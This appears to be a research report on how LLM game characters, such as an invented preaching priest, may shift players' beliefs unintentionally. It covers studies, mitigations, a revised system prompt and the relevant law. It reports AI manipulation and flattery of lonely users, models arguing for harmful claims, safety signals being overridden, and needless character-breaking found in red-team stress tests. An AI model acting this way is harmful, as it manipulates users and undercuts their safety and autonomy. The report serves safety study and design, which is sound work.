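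The most tempting shortcut is to test the product on simulated players. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated participants with 391 people in Britain. The people gave their views on basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, read three Reddit comments on each topic and answered again. Six models then simulated each person, using that person's age, personality and other details.

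When the models were given a participant's real starting opinion, five of the six showed no overall lean in their final answers. But they changed their answers more often than people did, and by smaller amounts, and most gave too few extreme answers. Without the real starting opinions they failed altogether, and the personal details did not reliably help. A simulated panel would therefore turn a few large shifts into many small ones, hiding the players whose opinions shift most, who are the ones the studio most needs to find. To get real starting opinions, the studio would have to survey real players, and by then it would already have recruited people for a trial.

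Another shortcut is to show a model the sermon and ask whether it would change someone's mind. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested this with 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models judged each reply separately and were wrong 41 to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

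Part of the problem may be the task, since people might also struggle to predict what will convince a stranger. But the models' answers also depended heavily on how the researchers worded the prompt. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the original poster, most of its errors were replies it wrongly found convincing. It mostly made the opposite error, dismissing convincing replies, when it judged the same set as an outside observer. A studio testing a sermon could therefore get a reassuring or an alarming result depending on how it worded the prompt.

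Models also underestimated how persuasive emotion is. Replies that relied on emotion alone changed people's minds 42% of the time, while the models predicted 24%. Only about 1% of replies were of this kind, so the gap is uncertain, but it suggests that models may underestimate the influence of a priest who relies mainly on stories and feelings.

Manipulation detectors are even worse at measuring changed beliefs. Shen and colleagues ran prompts from four earlier detection methods on all 1,035 of their conversations and compared the scores with how far each person's belief had moved. Nearly all the correlations were close to zero. The strongest, 0.137, was for a general rating of persuasiveness, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in belief change. The detectors may still be good at finding manipulative language, which is what they were built for.

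Asking models directly to predict the change worked better. Given the conversation and the person's first rating, four models reached correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. Some of that correlation may come from the first rating alone, because someone who starts at 5 out of 100 has little room to go down. The models' average predictions were also off by up to 2.8 points, more than the 2-point shift a studio might be looking for. A studio could use such predictions to choose which transcripts to read first, but it would still need the survey.

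Relying on human raters has problems too. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 9,702 judgements of which speaker in a pair of debate excerpts was more persuasive. The raters agreed only slightly (0.188 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). All nine AI systems ranked above all 13 human debaters in these judgements, but they did substantially worse when software decided the debates by formal rules of argument. Neither ranking measures whether anyone changed their mind. If a few testers call the priest unconvincing, the studio therefore learns very little about whether the priest persuades players.

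### Testing whether a model is willing to persuade

Some tests measure whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. FAR.AI's Attempt to Persuade Eval, described in *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), checks whether a model will try when told to. It covers 600 claims in six categories, from harmless opinions such as "cake is better than pie" to calls for violence. The model usually spends three rounds arguing for a claim with a simulated user who starts out disagreeing. A separate model then labels each message as an attempt to persuade or not.

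Using a model to label which messages attempt to persuade avoids the weaknesses of simulated users, because the result depends only on what the persuader writes. It also lets researchers test subjects too dangerous to try on people. The labels matched those of human judges 84% of the time, but the labelling model couldn't grade how strong an attempt was, and did hardly better than chance on a 100-step scale.

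A model that refuses to help with a harmful act may still argue for it. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with clearly harmful acts, but tried to persuade the simulated user of 59 of them. Results also change quickly between model generations. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for clearly harmful claims, while Gemini 3 Pro accepted nearly every request to do so. All three now have successors, so a studio should test the model it plans to use.

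The test is useful for harmful advice the creed could lead to, but not for the creed itself, because every model argued for harmless opinions whenever asked. The studio could have a simulated player ask the priest whether to stop taking medicine or stay with a violent partner, and check whether he still preaches acceptance. The player could also ask the herbalist the same questions, with no instruction for her to persuade, to see whether she takes a side.

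### Consent and debriefing

A trial of whether a character changes how players see their own lives needs their consent, even though studios often give players different versions of a game without asking. The Zurich researchers' covert experiment on ChangeMyView, which became public in 2025, raised severe ethical concerns, as Kowal and colleagues note. The forum's members had invited other people to change their minds, but had never agreed to have a machine tested on them. Similarly, someone who buys a game with a preacher in it has agreed to hear sermons, but not to take part in a study of their beliefs.

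Participants can give consent without being told the hypothesis. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might see persuasive information, but not that it would be about basic income. Such a warning may make people a little more guarded, but in the conspiracy experiments, telling people that an AI would try to change their minds hardly weakened the effect. The studio can probably warn participants without losing much accuracy.

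An ethics committee, which the company can set up itself, should review the plan before the trial starts. For example, an internal Google DeepMind board, chaired by independent academics, supervised the studies by Akbulut and colleagues. During a trial with live characters, someone has to be able to step in. Velez and colleagues built a system that alerted them immediately to sensitive or unsafe conversations.

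After the trial, the studio should tell players what it was about. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure people understood. Correcting invented facts is fairly simple, but a fact-check can't refute advice to accept your lot in life. Instead, the studio can explain that it wrote the priest to argue one side, present the best case for the other, and ask players about the belief again to see whether the debriefing worked.

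If the studio debriefs players straight away, the survey three weeks later measures people who have heard both sides. If it waits, some players spend three weeks under an influence they don't know about. Waiting seems defensible if the creed is mild, the players are healthy adults, and the consent form says that a full explanation will follow. But anyone who becomes distressed, or whose answers suggest that they have given up on something important, should get the explanation and an offer of help immediately.

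## How to reduce persuasion nobody planned

If a trial shows that the priest makes players more fatalistic, the studio can rewrite the character, limit his preaching, warn players or change how the model is trained. No published experiment seems to have tested any of these measures on a game character who preaches. In political conversations with chatbots, telling people what the chatbot is trying to do roughly halves its persuasive effect, while telling them only that it is an AI makes no measurable difference. Changing the priest's creed and what he does when a player talks about real life are probably the most promising measures, but the evidence for both is indirect.

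The studio should check its changes by comparing the original priest with the revised one. This takes more players than finding the problem did, because if a change halves the effect, the difference to detect between the two priests is only half as large as the original effect.

### Keep the creed inside the game

A game's writers can base a fictional creed on facts about the invented world and take out reasons that also hold outside it. Players can apply "worry changes nothing" to their own lives, which they can't do with "the river god drowns those who swim against him".

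Research on fiction gives mixed support for this. In *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, British and Belgian participants watched an episode of *The X-Files* with a strongly conspiracist plot. They enjoyed it but did not become more inclined to believe in conspiracies. But *Learning errors from fiction* (Marsh and Fazio, 2006) describes how readers pick up false information from stories, even when it contradicts common knowledge. Perhaps people resist the message of a plot more easily than a detail mentioned in passing. If so, the priest's casual remark about sleep or medicine may matter more than his theology. Neither study involved a character that participants could talk to.

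The model can undo the writers' work by improvising. Developers can give it a file of approved legends to draw on. Mian and colleagues reviewed 42 projects, 11 of which used a store of lore to control their characters. Developers can also use the system prompt to forbid health advice and discussion of real religions and politics. These rules are easy to add but do little to stop players who try to get around them.

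A stricter option is to have the model write lines only before the game's release. In one system that Mian and colleagues describe, the model wrote several versions of each line in advance, and a simple program chose among the approved ones during play. The studio could do this only for the sermons and keep live conversation for everything else. Hackenburg and colleagues found written messages less persuasive than conversations, so a fixed sermon might be about a third less persuasive than a live exchange. The drawback is that some questions about the creed will have no good answer ready.

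### When the player talks about real life

A studio can instruct the model playing a priest to drop the role when a player asks whether to leave her husband, since a sermon is not what she needs. However, it is hard to get models to do this well.

*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) gave three models the part of a game villain and told them to stay menacing, stay in character, keep the intensity right for the genre and respect the player's safety signals. Another model played the player in 240 conversations with each villain. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma4-31B, overrode the safety signals in 58% and 62% of conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly made the opposite mistake, breaking character in 73%.

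These rates overstate how often the models would fail in ordinary play, because the software searched for situations in which they failed. Some of Claude's failures may be what a studio wants, since they were most common when players tried to step outside the story. Still, depending on the model, the same instruction could produce a priest who preaches to a player in tears or one who drops the role and responds like a helpline when a player mentions a headache, so the studio has to test for both mistakes.

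The studio could also have a second model, rather than the one playing the priest, check each message and judge whether the player is talking about real life. If so, the game would pause the scene and reply in the studio's own voice. This check adds delay, and it will sometimes be wrong because "my brother died" might refer to the character's brother. When the meaning is unclear, the game can ask whether the player means their character or themselves.

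### Limit the preaching and the memory

Short lines help only partly, since the models that Hackenburg and colleagues held to human length and speed kept most of their persuasive effect.

Limiting how often the priest raises the creed may help more. Velez and colleagues' hidden chatbot had such a limit and hardly changed anyone's opinion, but its topic also came up rarely, so the experiment doesn't show how much the limit contributed. In the invented example of repeated sermons, cutting them from two a week to one a month roughly halved the accumulated effect.

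Having the game count the sermons is safer than relying on the model to limit them. After each sermon, the software can remove the paragraph about converting the player from the system prompt until a set time has passed. Of the 42 projects Mian and colleagues reviewed, only 3 used budgets such as limits on length or actions. The limit should apply only to sermons the priest starts, so that a curious player can still ask questions. It should also cover the other characters, or the herbalist may continue the preaching when the priest stops. Rewarding players for listening would work against the limit.

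Deciding how much a character should remember is harder. A priest who remembers a player's divorce can be kinder about it, but he can also use it to promote his creed. The studio could let him remember quests and vows but nothing about the player's own life. The same limit would hurt more in a companion app, where people come for the relationship. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, describes how continuity makes interruptions and memory failures matter emotionally. Forced breaks could hurt in the same way. They shorten exposure, but there seems to be no published test of whether they reduce persuasion.

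### Accuracy rules and a rival character

Instructing a model to use only truthful arguments made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, but the same instruction does little to limit a priest in a game, because the studio decides which of his legends are true. The studio can forbid the priest to make any claims about the real world, and that rule is easier to check than the accuracy of each claim.

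A priest in a game can say only true things and still mislead by leaving out other facts. He might describe every monk who found peace but not those who starved while waiting for fate to feed them. Someone else has to supply the missing cases, and that can be another character, such as a herbalist who remembers villagers who trusted the river and drowned.

A rival character could plausibly help, because players rarely argue with a machine and the rival could raise objections for them. But nobody seems to have tested this in a game. It also takes more work than it appears to, because characters in most of the systems in the review can't follow what other characters have said, so the studio would have to give the herbalist a written summary of the creed and the best reply to it. A weak reply may make the priest look stronger, while one that is too good may lead players to believe that giving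 up is always shameful, which is also a belief nobody planned to spread.

The herbalist would be most useful before the player reaches the temple. This timing follows the inoculation approach, which psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. People first meet a weakened form of an argument and learn to answer it, which prepares them for the full version. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis that found robust effects, including some resistance to arguments the lesson had not covered. It also describes a field experiment that showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users. The paper proposes using inoculation to teach people about AI but doesn't test it against a persuasive chatbot.

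### Labels and warnings

Labels and warnings are the best-tested measures. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw no notice, some saw a prominent AI label, and others saw the label along with the chatbot's purpose and its actual instructions, including the order to hide that purpose. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively.

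Two other experiments gave people different kinds of notice. DiGiuseppe and Robison (*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2026) told people that ChatGPT was biased against their party before it tried to correct an economic misconception they held. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026) had people choose an e-book with help from a chatbot that was secretly promoting a fifth of the catalogue. One group got a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels on the promoted books.

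| Notice | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Opinions moved 13.1 points, against 12.6 with no notice |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Opinions moved 6.3 points, against 12.6 |
| AI can be prompted to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | Opinions moved 48% less |
| ChatGPT is biased against your party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | Beliefs moved 28% less |
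| "Sponsored" labels and a warning | Salvi and colleagues | 55.5% chose a promoted book, against 61.2%, a gap that chance could explain |

The AI label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of each group knew this, and 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Labels on written messages don't reduce persuasion much either. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found no significant difference in persuasion among 1,601 Americans. Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, reports that believing the speaker was ChatGPT didn't change how persuasive it was, but believing it was a human expert made it more persuasive. However, *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), mentions a study in which a label did reduce persuasion.

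Reminders that a companion isn't human could even do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports on an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and can't judge them, and that a reminder may make an isolated person feel more alone. The paper doesn't measure this risk, but its argument is a good reason not to interrupt a distressed player with a standard notice.

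Warnings about purpose seem to work much better, but they may help less in games. Players already know that the priest wants to convert their character, and disclosure adds little when the intention is obvious. A warning of this kind also made little difference in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues. But players may not realise that the sermon could change how they see their own lives. Developers could post a notice at the temple door explaining that the priest gives only one side and that his creed isn't advice, though that wording is untested.

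A single notice when the game starts would probably do less. Marsh and Fazio found that warning readers about errors in fiction did not stop them from relying on the stories. Readers who had to press a key each time they noticed an error relied on the errors less, but still did so to some extent. Warnings also wear off. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, found that fake-news warnings helped briefly, but readers' political bias returned with time.

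Warnings can also make people resist good arguments. In an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, ChatGPT was telling the truth, yet the strongest warning cut the share of participants who completely gave up their misconception from 34% to 22%. It also slightly lowered participants' trust in AI. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust with their more general warning, so a studio that uses a warning should probably word it neutrally.

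### Screen the conversations and correct afterwards

A studio can check replies before players see them or review transcripts later. Velez and colleagues checked replies beforehand on a small scale. A second model checked whether each remark about basic income fitted the conversation, and the software deleted closing paragraphs in which the remark seemed forced. A studio could use the same method to delete a sermon that turns into career advice.

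*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) suggests training classifiers to recognise techniques such as fearmongering. It cites work in which 80 labelled examples were enough to train a good safety classifier. The number of replies to check is a bigger problem. Mian and colleagues calculate that a million daily players with 50 exchanges each would produce 50 million model calls a day, and that checking every reply would double that. Reviewing one reply in a hundred afterwards would take 500,000 checks a day, but it would come too late to protect the player and would involve reading private conversations.

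Screening for manipulative language will also miss a calm, honest sermon that changes someone's mind. The studio should have the classifier look for dialogue that applies the creed to the player's own life, which is closer to the harm the studio wants to prevent.

When prevention fails, correction is the fallback. An immediate rebuttal reversed the conspiracy beliefs that a model had just created, and *Debriefing works* reports a successful retraction after a fake-news study. But *You don't have to tell a story!* (Ecker, Butler and Hamby, 2020) notes that misinformation often keeps influencing people's reasoning after a clear correction. In the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues let people swap their book for a dollar, then revealed the promotion and offered the choice again. The share who kept the book fell by only about 5 percentage points. Keeping it isn't necessarily irrational,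 since a promoted book can still be good.

The game can show a short note from the writers when a player takes the vows or leaves the temple for good. The note can explain what the creed leaves out and why the writers created a character who believes it. This makes more sense than a correction in the closing credits, which players who never finish the game wouldn't see.

### What the model's developer can change

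Training on approval alone can reward flattery, so developers need to reward something else as well. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest using a classifier during training to penalise manipulative replies. They also suggest having AI critics point out problems to human raters, who may not notice manipulation and may even prefer a flattering answer.

In the invented example of the priest trained on ratings, telling lonely players that nobody else understands them raised their approval by 30 points. The penalty for such replies must outweigh that gain, even though the average over all players barely changes. If the classifier catches half of these replies, the penalty for each one it catches must exceed 60 points. Harmless replies flagged by mistake would get the same penalty, so the model might learn to avoid warmth altogether. El-Sayed and colleagues also warn that training a model to avoid a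 behaviour could make that behaviour easier to trigger with the right prompt, though they say it is unclear how far this happens.

Anyone who fine-tunes a model should also check whether it has started to argue unprompted. The simplest check is to ask the original and fine-tuned models the same neutral questions, without the priest's instructions, and compare how often each takes a side. A hundred questions are enough to detect a rise as large as the one Chang and colleagues found for conspiracy theories, but reliably detecting a rise from 25% to 33% takes about 500 for each model. If the priest's model takes sides more often, the studio can use it only for the priest and give the herbalist the original. Running two models costs more, but it keeps the unprompted arguing out of the rest of the game.

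### Conviction and good reasons

Some persuasion needs no remedy. If models persuade mostly by giving reasons, as Stafford believes, then a player who worries constantly and is convinced by a good argument to worry less has not obviously been harmed.

El-Sayed and colleagues partly agree. They separate harm done by the process, such as deceiving someone, from harm done by the outcome. They rank deception as the riskiest mechanism and personalisation as the least risky, and they see no process harm in fitting a rational argument to someone's interests. But they note that the outcome can still be harmful, as when an argument about speed leads someone to take a private jet. The priest's best argument could likewise lead someone to put off seeing a doctor.

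Persuading someone with good reasons is harder to justify for the priest in the game than for a chatbot that someone has asked for an argument. The player came for a story, hears one side and may not realise that they are forming a view about their own life. The studio should first deal with invented evidence, pressure on vulnerable players and personal advice. If a trial then still finds a small shift in healthy adults' views, it may be reasonable to accept it, as we do with novels.

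Reducing persuasion can also weaken the fiction. A priest who qualifies every sentence is dull, and *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (2025) points out that players quickly notice contradictions and breakdowns in AI characters. Most of the priest's conviction can stay, because he can be certain about his god without being certain about the player's job. But some of the best moments in fiction touch the reader's life, and a strict rule against this would remove them. The studio can have its writers script those scenes, so that someone has judged each line worth saying.

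### A revised instruction for the priest

The original instruction told the priest to win the player over but didn't set any limits. The version below restricts that aim to the story. The game's software still has to count sermons, limit memory and screen replies, because a model may not always follow its instructions.

| Instruction to the model | Measure |
|---|---|
| You believe completely in the river god, and you want the player's character to take your vows. | Conviction, with an aim that stays in the story |
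| Argue only from the legends in the attached file. Do not invent saints or miracles. | A creed that belongs to the game world |
| Do not discuss real religions or politics. Make no claims about real people's health, work or relationships. | A ban in place of an accuracy rule |
| Speak in three sentences or fewer. Preach once per visit at most, then talk about something else unless the player asks. | Limits on length and frequency |
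| Admit that the herbalist disagrees with you, and give her best reason fairly. | A rival view, against one-sided selection |
| Accept a refusal. Never use guilt, fear or anything the player has told you about their own life. | A ban on manipulation, and a limit on memory |
| If you can't tell whether the player means their character or themselves, ask. | A check before leaving the role |
| If the player means their own life, or sincerely asks whether the creed is true, stop playing the priest. Explain that you are an AI playing a character who argues for one side, and that the creed is invented and is not advice. | Leaving the role, with disclosure of purpose |
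| If the player seems distressed or in danger, stop the scene and show the studio's help message. | Protection for vulnerable players |

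## What laws and developers' own rules require

Little in the law or in AI developers' own rules requires a studio to rewrite its priest along these lines. EU law bans some unintended manipulation, but only if it is likely to cause significant harm, and a slight shift towards fatalism is usually unlikely to do so. Companion chatbot laws in California and New York deal mainly with disclosure and suicide, not with what users come to believe. Some developers' rules cover persuasion more directly, but they bind the developers, not the studio.

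### The EU ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, bans certain techniques that have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. The words "or the effect" mean the ban can cover unintended persuasion. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, set out four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply, with a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm.

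| Condition | What it requires | Does the priest meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sale or use | A company puts an AI system on the EU market or uses it there | Yes, once the game is on sale in the EU |
| Technique | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably not with an open sermon, but possibly if he exploits a player's grief |
| Distortion | The technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, and they decide differently as a result | Doubtful for a shift of 4 points in a survey |
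| Harm | Significant physical, psychological or financial harm follows or is reasonably likely | Not for most adults, but possibly for a player who stops taking medicine |

The Commission interprets "purposefully" broadly enough to include manipulative techniques that no human intended the system to use. A system can learn these techniques, for example, because its training data contained many of them or because people rated them highly. This interpretation would cover the invented priest who learned from players' ratings to tell lonely people that nobody else understands them.

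Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt, as long as the provider has taken appropriate steps against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. Similarly, the Commission says that invented facts may not count as deception if the provider has warned users and added safeguards, and if the system isn't meant for or used in sensitive areas such as health. Inventing legends is therefore much safer legally for a priest character than inventing facts about sleep or medicine.

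The third condition concerns people's decisions. The Commission considers influence on opinions and beliefs when it assesses whether someone's choices were free, but the ban probably doesn't cover a character that makes a player a little more fatalistic without changing what they do. Authorities normally consider the average member of the affected group, but they can consider a particular individual when the influence is tailored to each person, as it may be when a character responds to whatever the player types. They can also act before the distortion has happened, using scientific knowledge and information about a system's real-life impact to show that it is likely, so a randomised trial of the priest could become evidence.

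For the fourth condition, the Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. In one of its examples, which resembles the priest, a wellbeing chatbot meant to keep people healthy exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into dangerous exercise. The chatbot falls under the ban if significant harm is likely and the provider took no suitable precautions, even though the provider did not intend this. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's official explanation of its aims, adds that harm may accumulate over time, which could apply to a sermon repeated in every session.

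The ban applies only if the harm to each affected person is significant. If a million players each become slightly more fatalistic, it probably doesn't apply, even though the total effect on society might be larger than that of a few serious cases.

Companies are also not responsible for outside causes they couldn't reasonably foresee. The Commission's example is a person who becomes depressed over life events the provider doesn't know about. That defence is weaker if the player told the priest about those events and the priest replied with a sermon.

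Under the guidelines, the ban does not cover lawful persuasion. Such persuasion can appeal to emotion as well as reason, but it must be open about its aims, give relevant and accurate information, and leave people able to judge for themselves. The priest meets these conditions for his aim inside the story, but not for any effect he has on the player's own outlook, which even the studio may not know about.

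Article 5(1)(b) sets a lower bar for prohibiting systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require a particular technique or proof that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired, but significant harm must still be likely. One of the Commission's examples is a game that uses AI to give children unpredictable, personalised rewards so that they play compulsively. Loneliness alone doesn't count as one of these vulnerabilities, because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may still break Article 5(1)(a).

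Consumer law may be a more practical concern. The EU's rules on unfair commercial practices do not require significant harm, and a company can break them even with accurate information if the presentation misleads buyers. If an AI priest's sermons in a game lead players to pay real money for monastic robes, the studio could have a legal problem even without proof that the sermons harmed anyone.

### Enforcement so far

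The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists manipulation first among nine banned practices and gives February 2025 as the start of the ban. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices* that the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

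About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under it. The think tank says enforcement began in August 2025, but the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives August 2026. The lack of cases is therefore probably due more to how new the system is than to how companies behave.

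That report reviewed whether the list of bans needed to change. The Commission proposed no new ban on AI companions because existing bans may already cover companions that manipulate people harmfully, but it plans to monitor AI companions closely. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the bans. People can also complain or go to court, according to EUbusiness' article on the newest ban, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026).

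The AI Act separately requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. The Commission expects visible labels to reduce harmful effects on people's opinions and beliefs. But in an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, an AI label made no measurable difference, so a studio could meet the labelling duty and leave the priest as persuasive as before.

### The EU code for the most advanced models

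The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to the companies that develop the most capable models. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks they must always assess. Unlike Article 5, it covers distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour, and it specifically mentions long exchanges in which people can't reasonably detect the influence.

The code's definition is harder to apply to unintended persuasion. It describes "strategic distortion" that targets large populations or powerful decision-makers, which suggests a deliberate plan. But the code's list of possible causes includes a model's own tendency to manipulate and its number of users. A developer could therefore reasonably include unintended persuasion in its assessment, though the code doesn't clearly require that.

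The code is voluntary. A European Commission Q&A page explains that signing it is one way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act's duties for developers, which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. The safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. The Act currently presumes that this group includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the code, a studio that rents such a model doesn't have to assess it, and no one has to assess the priest.

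### Companion chatbot laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which regulates companion chatbots, exempts a bot in a video game if it is limited to replies about the game. The bot must not be able to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on anything unrelated to the game. The character in *Where Winds Meet* who suggested fried potatoes with ketchup might be close to breaking the rule on unrelated conversation.

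The priest could lose the exemption as soon as he responds to a player who tells him about a divorce. An instruction to avoid the subject may not be enough, because the exemption depends on what the bot *can* discuss. The revised priest, who leaves his role when a player is upset, could lose it too, because if the model then talks to the player about depression, it is discussing mental health. A fixed help message with a crisis line is probably safer legally.

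Without the exemption, the priest counts as a companion chatbot only if he can also meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. If he does count as one, the studio must have a published protocol for conversations about suicide and must tell users that he is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must give this notice in any case to users it knows are minors, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

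These duties apply regardless of intent, but none of them concerns beliefs. For example, a 15-year-old could hear a ten-minute sermon every evening for a year without triggering the three-hour reminder.

In September 2026, California passed more laws to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A studio that relies on the game exemption should check whether it also applies under the newer laws.

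New York's law doesn't appear to exempt games, but it defines a companion more narrowly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the definition refers to a chatbot's ability to remember users and start conversations unprompted. A priest character who forgets the player's personal life and waits for the player to speak first would be less likely to qualify. Limiting his memory would therefore reduce both the legal risk and the risk of manipulation.

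China's proposed rules come closer to regulating influence itself. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft would forbid providers from using misleading information or emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions, and from making psychological control or dependence a design goal. The first prohibition could cover unintended persuasion, but the second depends on the provider's intent. Services with a million registered users would need a security assessment. The current text may differ from the draft, so a studio that sells in China should check it.

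### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

Courts may settle some of these questions before lawmakers do. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged users' delusions, among other harms. OpenAI responds that it has built strong protections for younger users.

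Nobody claims that OpenAI wanted its users to become deluded. The states' theory rests on the gap between what the company told the public and what the product did, so it could cover unintended persuasion without any special law. These are still allegations, and encouraging a delusion in someone who is already ill is far more serious than slightly changing someone's outlook. But the theory gives the studio a reason not to advertise the priest as harmless if its own trial found otherwise.

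### What the developers have promised

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to undo. "Severe" means something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

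This is a consistent way to prioritise catastrophes, but it excludes gradual influence almost by definition, because a change in outlook that builds up over months is neither immediate nor clearly permanent. Two of the three replacements also target people who deliberately misuse the product, so only the behaviour rules cover accidents.

OpenAI reorganised those rules, called the Model Spec, in October 2026. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the rules now follow five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent. A model that made players fatalistic when they only wanted to play a game would seem to fall short of both. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style because it expects more capable models to use judgement. Studios therefore have fewer specific guidelines to test a character against.

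Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework treats this as a form of misuse and sets a threshold for models that could substantially and systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. A game character such as a fantasy priest falls far below that threshold.

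The rules most relevant to unintended persuasion are in the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes the character it wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic wants Claude to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. It also wants Claude to offer balanced views where relevant, be wary of promoting its own opinions and help people think for themselves. Anthropic reasons that Claude talks to so many people that small nudges could have a large effect on society.

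Anthropic's constitution for Claude still permits role-play and arguing for a side on request, so Claude can play a character such as a priest. Stating a value in the constitution doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues instructed it to.

### Which rules bind the studio

| Rule | Whom it binds | How it affects a game studio |
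|---|---|---|
| EU manipulation bans | Companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU | Directly |
| EU code of practice | Developers of the most advanced models who sign it | Only through the model's safeguards |
| California's companion law | Whoever offers a companion chatbot to Californians | Directly, if the priest counts as a companion |
| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's risk frameworks | The developer, by its own promise | Hardly at all |
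| Model Spec and Claude's constitution | The developer, as aims for training | Through how the model tends to behave |
| A developer's terms of use | Customers who accept them | By contract |

The last row matters because the Commission expects developers to ban prohibited practices in their terms of use. It also expects each company to take the precautions it is best placed to take. The developer can reduce a model's general tendency to manipulate, but only the studio knows that the model is playing a priest, how often he preaches and whether the game rewards players for listening. The EU bans also apply to open-source systems, so a studio can't avoid them by running a free open model.

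### Rules based on effects

The best argument for judging effects instead of intentions is that nobody may have intended the effect, and a player the priest harms is no better off because the harm was accidental. Requiring intent would also give companies a reason not to find out what their products do. Product safety law in other industries already judges effects, so a toy that chokes children is illegal whatever its designer intended.

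However, effects on beliefs are much harder to prove than a choking hazard. Even a large trial can't show that the priest changed any particular player's mind, because a player who gave up looking for work after hearing his sermons may have given up anyway. Large companies could afford the trials that such a rule would require, but a studio of five people probably couldn't.

The other objection is about freedom of speech. Novels, films and sermons change what people believe, and many people value them partly for that reason. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. It held that video games are protected speech, and that studies linking violent games to aggression didn't prove that the games caused it. Courts haven't settled whether lines a model writes live have the same protection.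 In May 2025, the federal judge in the case over Sewell Setzer's death declined, at that early stage, to treat Character.AI's output as speech.

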